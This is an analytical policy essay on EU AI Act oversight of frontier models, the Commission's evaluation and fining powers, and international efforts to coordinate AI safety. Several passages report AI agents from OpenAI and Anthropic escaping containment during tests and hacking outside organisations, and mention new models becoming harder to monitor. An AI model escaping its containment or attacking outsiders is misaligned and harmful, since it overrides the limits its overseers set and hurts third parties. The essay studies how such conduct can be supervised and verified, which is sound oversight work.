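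A model can enter this category in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the law firm Steptoe defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide that it is equivalent to such models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

Capability is hard to measure, so the act includes a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that computer chips do. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach that number in about a month:

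10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

California's threshold is ten times as high. The AI Act also lacks California's exemption for developers with lower revenue, so a small European developer that crosses the EU threshold takes on the same four duties as OpenAI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, and at some point it probably should. Otherwise, as the most advanced models improve, the strictest rules will apply to more and more models that are well behind them.

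Developers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of these models, according to a Commission page about its new powers. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier model before anyone can buy it.

### What Article 55 requires

The extra duties are in *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD. A developer must evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous, such as help with a weapon. The developer must document these tests, but the article doesn't require testers from outside the company.

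The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" matters because Amodei worries mainly about what happens inside the labs.

The developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, so this requirement evidently had some effect even before the Commission could punish violations.

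The last duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the main concern was to stop people or AI from stealing a model. Containing an AI agent is a different task from preventing theft, although good security helps with both.

Much depends on terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", which Article 55 leaves open.

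### The code of practice and the AI Omnibus

The code of practice for general-purpose AI turns these terms into more concrete commitments. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer may use it to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU has a harmonised standard, an official technical norm that would replace the code for this purpose. Developers who follow neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Meta refused when it came out.

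The code comes closer to Amodei's proposal than the act does. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. The European Commission, in a call for workshop participants, described the evaluators' independence and qualifications as critical to the arrangement's credibility. The AI Office was still working out with experts what the requirements for both should be.

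The code also contains a commitment that is a little like pacing. Signatories promise to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A company that followed this strictly would wait whenever its safety work had fallen behind. But each company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Rivals who each want to release first will be tempted to find the risk acceptable, which is the problem Amodei wants an agreement to solve.

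The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that Germany had pressed for, took effect in the summer of 2026. Its biggest change was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. Constantin writes that it did not change the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission's edition of the act, which labels every passage that the Omnibus added or changed, supports her on at least two important articles. Neither Article 51, on which models count as systemic-risk, nor Article 101, on fines, has a label. Germany's campaign for simpler rules has therefore done little for the companies that Amodei wants to slow down.

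### Amodei's requests beside the law

| What Amodei asked for | What EU law provides | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators based permanently in each frontier company | Outside evaluations under the voluntary code, with exceptions; the Commission can send its own experts for a particular evaluation | Falls short, because nobody stays |
| Access to training processes as well as finished models | A duty to assess risks from development; the Commission can demand access to a model at the level employees have | Goes further because the access is compulsory, but it is access to the model and may not cover the training process |
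| Freedom for evaluators to publish | The Commission's experts must keep confidential information secret | Falls short |
| Limits on the speed of progress | No limit in the act; code signatories continue only if they judge the risks acceptable | Almost no rule |
| Permission for competitors to coordinate | Common rules through the code and later standards; no exemption from competition law | Covers safety standards but not an agreement on speed |

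The law is strongest on access. On 20 July, nearly eight weeks before Amodei's essay, the Commission adopted detailed rules for its evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that host it. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is very close to the "employee-like access" that Amodei offered. The Commission can also make a company switch off the logs that would show what the inspectors had looked at. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, but a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

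However, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows an evaluation only if the documents the Office requested were insufficient to tell whether the company complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The evaluation has a defined purpose and ends when the Commission has its answer. The power also applies to "the model", while Amodei wanted evaluators to assess "training pipelines and processes". The Commission can ask about those in writing but may not be able to watch them.

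The EU rules are stronger on independence. The Commission chooses the experts, so Karpf's objection that METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic let it in would not apply. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. METR's work at Anthropic could therefore count against it. Few organisations know how to evaluate a frontier model, and most of them learned by working with the labs, so a strict reading of these criteria would rule out many of the best candidates.

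Amodei's plan is clearly better for the public when it comes to publication, because METR publishes its own findings. An expert sent by the Commission reports to the Commission and has to protect business secrets and other sensitive information. Under the code, signatories promise not to retaliate against other evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. But the promise doesn't give anyone a right to access, so it only protects evaluators who already have it.

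EU law reduces the need for companies to coordinate, because they don't have to negotiate common safety standards with each other if they all follow the same code. But neither the act nor the code exempts an agreement to train more slowly from competition law.

### Must a company prove that its model is safe?

Regnier's statement that companies must prove their services safe suggests that a model must pass a test before it goes on sale. Virkkunen came close to describing such a test in July, when she said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models "must be evaluated, and mitigation measures carefully assessed", before companies place them on the EU market.

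But the company evaluates its own model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories of the code also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. The Commission doesn't have to, and the company can release the model without waiting for an evaluation.

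The burden of proof is therefore split between the company and the Commission. A company has to show how it complies, and one that follows neither the code nor a standard has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. To fine a company, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company that keeps thorough documents but reaches a mistaken conclusion could well escape a fine.

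EU law does require a check before sale for high-risk AI systems, which people easily confuse with systemic-risk models. A system is a finished product, usually with a model inside. It counts as high-risk because of what people use it for, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, even if the model inside is ordinary. The company has to complete a conformity assessment, which means checking the product against the AI Act's requirements and declaring that it meets them. The company may do this itself for most uses, but an outside body has to take part for some, such as AI in many medical devices.

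If a recruitment company built a tool on Claude to rank applicants, the tool would need a conformity assessment, but Claude would not. The Omnibus has postponed these checks to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. When Regnier spoke in September 2026, the part of the AI Act that best fits his description didn't yet apply, and it doesn't cover frontier models themselves.

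### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

The Commission would rather hold technical discussions with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", than punish them. It said in advance that this preference would not change in August. Since August, however, a company can no longer end a discussion by declining to answer.

If discussions fail, the Commission can use its formal powers over documents, testing and sales. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93*, it can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

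In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the company must appear on first examination to have broken the law. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to slow a frontier model, though it can stop only sales in Europe.

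The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover.

The maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger companies. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

Below that point, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of a year's sales. But the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

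For the largest labs, €1.2 billion is about eleven days' sales. A company that believes a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry might be willing to pay that. It would probably worry more about an order to leave the EU market.

The Commission also has few people to do the work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By another count, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers began. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. A team of that size at each of five leading labs would require 30 people, nearly the whole evaluation unit. The Commission plans to pay for more testing capacity, especially in cybersecurity, but Virkkunen said in July that this should be ready only by 2027. By October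 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than that suggests. He had found the supervisors very cooperative until then. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Employees who think their lab is hiding a danger can now report it to an authority that can demand documents, though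 this is a small substitute for an on-site evaluator.

Virkkunen told Euractiv at the time that the requests didn't go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Among other things, the Commission asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. It had asked about the central element of Amodei's plan more than two weeks before he proposed it. A separate round of questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

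She gave more detail on 9 October, in remarks to the scientific panel. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions about security included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that on the same day Virkkunen described Europe's existing rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The German digital ministry had said in September that such agents would require new policy, so Berlin and Brussels disagreed about this that autumn.

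On 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Anthropic was inviting METR into its offices at about the same time, so the case is relevant to anyone who relies on voluntary openness.

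Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, no formal proceedings had begun.

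Opening proceedings would not mean that the companies had broken the law. Before fining them or closing the case, the Commission would have to send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if the case goes to court). Frontier labs release new models every few months, so a decision could easily concern models that are no longer in use.

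### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is probably that the AI Act doesn't apply to the incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes this wording and adds that a second article excludes such models from the whole act. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so several lawyers have argued since October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

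The argument is strong for the OpenAI prototype that the company never meant to release. The act doesn't treat a model that never reaches the market as a general-purpose model, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it. This exclusion is sensible because researchers sometimes have to build a dangerous model to study it, and legislators didn't want every university experiment to require a filing in Brussels.

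People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, by contrast, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 is the best support for this view, because legislators who wanted developers to consider only finished products would have had little reason to include it. The lawyers can reply that the duty applies only to models that reach the market, though for those models it also covers development. On that reading, the Commission could examine how OpenAI developed a model it later sold, but not how it developed the abandoned prototype, even if both took part in the same attack.

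The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so if Anthropic was testing a version of Claude that European customers could already use, it can't rely on the exemption for that test.

The Commission may also be able to use its own guidance about models that companies use internally. Legally, a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, but the Commission's 2024 guidance, citing the act's introductory notes, doesn't extend the exemption to models with systemic risk. A lab whose engineers in an EU office use an unreleased frontier model every day to write code might therefore already have placed it on the market. This would bring the law much closer to covering Amodei's first concern, AI that helps to build the next AI. It would help less with the summer's incidents, because a cyberattack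 test in an American lab would be unlikely to count as a system in service in Europe.

OpenAI's report to the EU doesn't prove that the act applies, or that OpenAI accepts that it does. A careful company reports an incident even when it isn't sure whether it has to.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, a fine based only on the Hugging Face attack would be easy to challenge. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in mid-July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and EU law doesn't allow authorities to punish conduct with a penalty that came into force only afterwards. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August, when the power to fine took effect, or that the company's answers to the autumn's questions were incomplete or misleading.

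## Can AI oversight work without the United States and China?

According to 凤凰网, the spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry endorsed international coordination on AI on 14 September and added that effective regulation would need the United States and China to take part. Anadolu Ajansı instead reports the spokesperson as saying that effective international oversight needs the two countries. Hardly anyone would dispute that, because an international regime without the countries that build most frontier models would have little to oversee. 凤凰网's wording is more controversial. The ministry probably didn't mean that the EU's own rules can't work without Washington and Beijing, as that wording implies, because in March it had put forward the bill naming the German authorities that will supervise compliance with the AI Act.

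### How one country's rules can fail

The United States and China dominate advanced AI models, computing power and applications, according to *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from Clingendael, a Dutch international relations institute. EU governments therefore have very few frontier labs to inspect at home. Companies can also avoid one country's rules by training their models in another. Competitors that aren't subject to any rules are a bigger problem for slowing AI development, though.

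Suppose that at today's speed American labs are 12 months away from a critical level of capability, and that the best Chinese lab is four months behind them. If the Americans halve their speed, they need 24 months. The Chinese lab keeps its speed and gets there after 16. The Americans have given up a year, but the world has gained only four months before somebody reaches the level:

time gained = the smaller of the leader's delay and the follower's lag = the smaller of 12 and 4 = 4 months.

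The four months are an assumption, but Parrack also puts the American lead in research at only a few months. If the Chinese lab halved its speed as well, the world would gain the full 12 months. This is the best argument for the German position, at least on speed.

But China may not be able to keep up its present speed, because it may depend partly on imitating American models or may run short of chips. If it slowed to three quarters of that speed, it would need a little over 21 months, and the world would gain about nine months. A slowdown without China could therefore still help, depending on how much China can do without American help.

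### Why the G7?

The ministry said Berlin was taking the matter to the G7, which includes the United States but not China. Even an agreement among all G7 members would therefore bring in only one of the two countries the ministry considers necessary. Both countries belong to the G20 and the UN.

There are still decent reasons to start with the G7. A small group of allies can settle its own position before anyone negotiates with Beijing, and Amodei lists agreement among democracies before agreement with authoritarian states. Starting with the G7 has worked in finance. In 1999 it set up the Financial Stability Forum to coordinate the supervision of banks and markets, but it took a global financial crisis before the G20 turned the forum into the Financial Stability Board ten years later, with China as a member. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, presumably modelled on it.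 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the French AI-safety group CeSIA and two other organisations have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal.

The G7's work on AI has been mostly voluntary. Its Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct in 2023 that developers of advanced AI can choose to follow. In June 2026 G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at their summit in Evian. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) describes the leaders' offer as a bid to get frontier models shared. Five days earlier, Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest models. America's allies were worried that summer about getting frontier models at all, and a government asking for access is badly placed to demand slower development.

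The German initiative had apparently produced no G7 agreement by early November. On 9 November several governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the international work that the signatories were building on, including the Hiroshima process, the Evian meeting and two events from late September. It lists nothing that the G7 did after the German statement, though the signatories would have had good reason to mention a new G7 result.

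Later that month Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The US government, which Germany most needs to persuade, will set the G7's agenda when it takes over the presidency in January 2027.

### What Merz signed a week later

Germany took a more definite step outside the G7. On 21 September Chancellor Merz, von der Leyen and the leaders or foreign ministers of about twenty countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president published. They want testing before release to be mandatory, and they want companies to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

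The leaders' boldest request was that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed levels of capability. They asked only that states explore the idea, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. But Merz had now endorsed the idea of an international body, as well as independent evaluation, the half of Amodei's appeal that his digital ministry hadn't addressed.

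Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed the appeal. Italy isn't on the published list either. Germany and Canada were therefore the only G7 countries that had signed, which suggests that Berlin would struggle to get a common position even among its allies. The missing signatures don't prove opposition, since the appeal stayed open to other leaders and France produced its own declaration in November. Germany wasn't among the first signatories of the French declaration.

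### Amodei's third step and the export controls

Like the German ministry, Amodei wants both countries involved. In November, he restated his third step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Those controls limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China.

Amodei's plan uses chip controls to gain time for the democracies even if Beijing agrees to nothing. In the example above, the American slowdown lost most of its benefit because the Chinese lab kept working at full speed. If that lab couldn't buy enough chips, it would fall behind. The ministry's statement, as reported, contains no such alternative. If the ministry is right that effective regulation needs China, a Chinese refusal leaves Germany without a plan, while Amodei would still have the first two steps and the chip controls.

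But the controls also make the third step harder. Amodei is asking China to accept limits on AI while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, and he has said that authoritarian states must not be first. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return. One benefit is less danger from runaway agents, which may be enough for an agreement on biological weapons. It is probably not enough for an agreement on speed, because China would be promising to stay behind.

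Washington could offer chips in exchange, but that may do little to persuade Beijing. The American think tank CSIS says in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that none of Nvidia's advanced H200 AI chips had reportedly reached China, although the US Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some sales. China's own restrictions on buying the chips were the obstacle. Beijing is evidently willing to do without some American chips, most likely to give its own chipmakers customers.

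This also makes verification harder. A foreign government can estimate how many Nvidia chips China has from sales records, but it has no such records for chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese data centres. If the controls push China to make more of its own chips, other countries will know less about how many it has.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement on pace would be worthless if one side could break it unnoticed. Inspectors would have to know how much computing power each country has, what its labs are training and how they use the models they already have.

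Computing power is the easiest of these to check because large training runs need large buildings. But a run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is small enough to hide. The 10,000 chips in the earlier calculation needed 29 days to reach it, and 2,000 of the same chips would need about five months, in a data centre that would not attract attention. A run a hundred times as large would take those 2,000 chips 40 years. To finish it in four months, a developer would need roughly 240,000 chips and a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and other governments could find a site like that by satellite.

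Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. An agreement with a fixed computing threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models over time. If the threshold fell, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

It is much harder to see what the chips are being used for. A lab can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and write code for its next model in the afternoon. Someone watching the building from outside can't tell which is happening, but the rules Amodei wants depend on that distinction. Only an embedded evaluator with access to internal records could check whether a lab was keeping to his proposed waiting period.

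Either country seems unlikely to accept the other's evaluators. Anthropic probably wouldn't show Chinese inspectors the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, and a Chinese lab would be just as wary of American ones. Inspectors from a neutral body might be more acceptable. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. But AI would be harder to monitor than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because a lab can copy a model's weights in minutes and keep training the copy elsewhere.

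Some incidents can come to light without the lab disclosing them, because an agent that attacks outsiders leaves victims who may notice, as Hugging Face did. But the most useful warnings may come from agents that misbehave and are caught inside the lab, and other countries would depend on the lab and its government to be honest about those cases.

Governments were only beginning to discuss these problems in the autumn. The Paris Call lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for quick results. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's edition, also includes "verification", but the Canadian edition does not. The two offices most likely posted different drafts. Even so, because the official versions differ, signatories can't be said to have promised much on verification.

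### China's answer

On 14 September, the day of the German statement, Anadolu Ajansı ran a headline saying that China regards the proposal to slow AI development as a "Cold War tactic". The headline doesn't name a speaker, so it is weak evidence of settled policy. The charge is understandable, since Amodei had just written that the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead. Mistral, itself a Western company, also suspected American labs of protecting their position.

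Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. If Beijing believes it is ahead, it has less reason to agree to slow AI development.

China isn't opposed to regulating AI, though. Euronews' *West erwägt KI-Bremse* (2026) described it in July as catching up quickly, with its own oversight and with open-source models. But its oversight has a different aim. Clingendael notes that Chinese rules require the output of generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". A government can strictly control what a chatbot writes about politics without having any rule on how fast a lab automates its research. Negotiators who want China to take part would do best to focus on dangers that both the United States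 and China fear.

Two weeks after the headline, China's official position was softer. During a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, President Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. On that visit, Xi sounded closer to the German chancellor's appeal than Trump did.

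### Washington's channel with Beijing

During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the AI dialogue. In AI research, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". The White House promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese side promised one in November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms.

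In the published wording, the two countries agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create the channel. They don't define an incident or promise to report one within a given time, and neither has to change anything its labs do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which are probably the right comparison for the channel. A hotline lets a government ask quickly whether an attack on its networks was deliberate or came from an escaped agent. The answer could prevent a serious misunderstanding, and the hotline can work without inspections.

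The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972. Countries can therefore set up a direct line of communication long before they agree to limits, or without agreeing to any.

The September agreement built on earlier contacts. The United States and China agreed on shared guardrails for advanced models when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The two countries were thus already talking to each other, without Europe, before the German ministry said they had to take part.

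The United States has been much less receptive to wider agreements. In February its delegation to an AI summit in India advocated "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Washington is apparently willing to deal with China as an equal rival, but it doesn't want an international body with authority over American companies, which Merz's institution would be if it had any powers.

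The US government reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when campaigners wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Other countries can't rely on American reviews whose rules they haven't seen.

Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The accord is probably closer to a recommendation, which a lab could decline without breaking the law, because in the same essay Amodei proposes a federal law to make such evaluators compulsory. He would have little need for that law if the accord already required them. The accord does suggest that the White House has become more open to outside inspection, but not to a slower pace of AI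 development.

None of the main agreements of the autumn includes all three governments.

| Initiative | United States | China | Germany | What the participants undertake or ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Ask for testing before release, shared incident reports and a possible international institution |
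| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25–26 September | Takes part | Takes part | No role | Exchange views and set up the channel |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results |

### What the EU can do alone

People who think the EU should act without the United States and China can point to its market. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its safety programme. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. The EU needs only the enforcement powers that the Commission has had since August for this, not a treaty with Washington.

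The strongest evidence for this view is the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, the Commission asked about the incidents, what the companies had changed afterwards, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies replied, even though no American law required them to and Trump's government had not agreed to anything.

The US government was not among the Paris Call's first signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were. They promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face signed too, although people at all three had objected to Amodei's proposed slowdown or its likely effects. European companies that refuse to slow down are evidently willing to be evaluated, so an agreement on testing has a much better chance than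 one on speed.

CeSIA says the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the signatories commit to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and the promise is only as strict as those standards. A lab based in a country with no binding standard commits to very little by signing. Neither Google nor any Chinese company was among the first signatories.

The Commission's threat to close its market to a lab is also weaker if the lab's own government may cut off Europe's access first. Dutch state secretary Aerdts confirmed to parliament in August that Europe had no right of appeal against the American cut-off in June (Aerdts, 2026).

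A Chinese lab that gives its models away is even harder to influence. It has no European sales to lose, and once people have downloaded the weights, the Commission can't recall every copy. The Commission can act against European companies that offer such a model to customers, but that doesn't slow the lab.

The EU also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In the open letter that Uuk describes, CeSIA and its partners argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results. Europe could do this without anyone's permission. That capacity would also be useful in a later agreement with the United States and China, which would need inspectors, because both countries might prefer European inspectors to each other's.

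How much the EU can achieve alone therefore depends on the danger. It can make a company test a chatbot properly before selling it to Europeans, which protects them whatever China does. It can push American labs to contain their agents better, which also helps people outside Europe. But it can't stop a race between labs in California and Hangzhou, so the German ministry is right about that danger.

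### The push for a global pact

In the last weeks of the year, European politicians pressed harder for an agreement that would include everyone. At the November summit in Dublin, António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the leaders would return to the issue in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That timetable is slow if Amodei is even roughly right to fear a dangerous swarm by September 2027.

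The American midterm elections gave Brussels some hope. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. She was right to be cautious, because Trump can veto any law Congress passes to bind American labs, and only a president can negotiate a treaty.

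On 1 December EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety and said Europe should lead the effort to control advanced systems, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, a short summary of a Politico report. The warning in the title was presumably Amodei's second essay, published the day before. The summary mentions France's minister, who said Europe had a strong role to play in shaping worldwide rules, but it doesn't mention Germany's, so Berlin's position on the pact is uncertain. It would be odd for Germany to oppose a pact after its ministry had asked for American and Chinese participation and its chancellor had signed the September appeal, but a minister can support one in principle and still object to any limit on European development.

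The ministers have better forums than the G7. In July, all UN members held their first meeting dedicated to AI governance in Geneva, as the EU's representative noted in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN secretary-general wants countries to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but agreement among more than 190 countries usually takes longer. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI deal during his country's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reports. This looks like the most promising route because the G20 is small enough to negotiate in and includes both the United States and China, although Britain hadn't signed the September appeal.

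### Evidence for and against the German claim

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the outcome will be a good test of the claim that effective regulation needs both the United States and China. If the labs respond by changing how they contain agents in all their tests, including those in the United States, Europe will have achieved something important without either government. If they instead delay their models in Europe, or follow stricter procedures only for European products, the German ministry's broader claim will look much stronger.

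Testers could use the recent delays at American labs to study how fast Chinese labs, as well as European ones, catch up. If Chinese models narrow the gap by about the length of the delays, a slowdown without China gains little time. If the Chinese labs slow down too, Amodei is right that democracies can begin on their own.

China's use of the incident channel would help show whether it can be a partner at all. A government that used the channel to report an accident in one of its own labs, before any foreign victim had noticed, would be sharing information it could have kept secret. Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to report such accidents. If either did report one, agreements that depend on more trust would become easier to imagine. If both stay silent through the next serious incident, it will be hard to believe that they would report honestly on how fast they are training AI.
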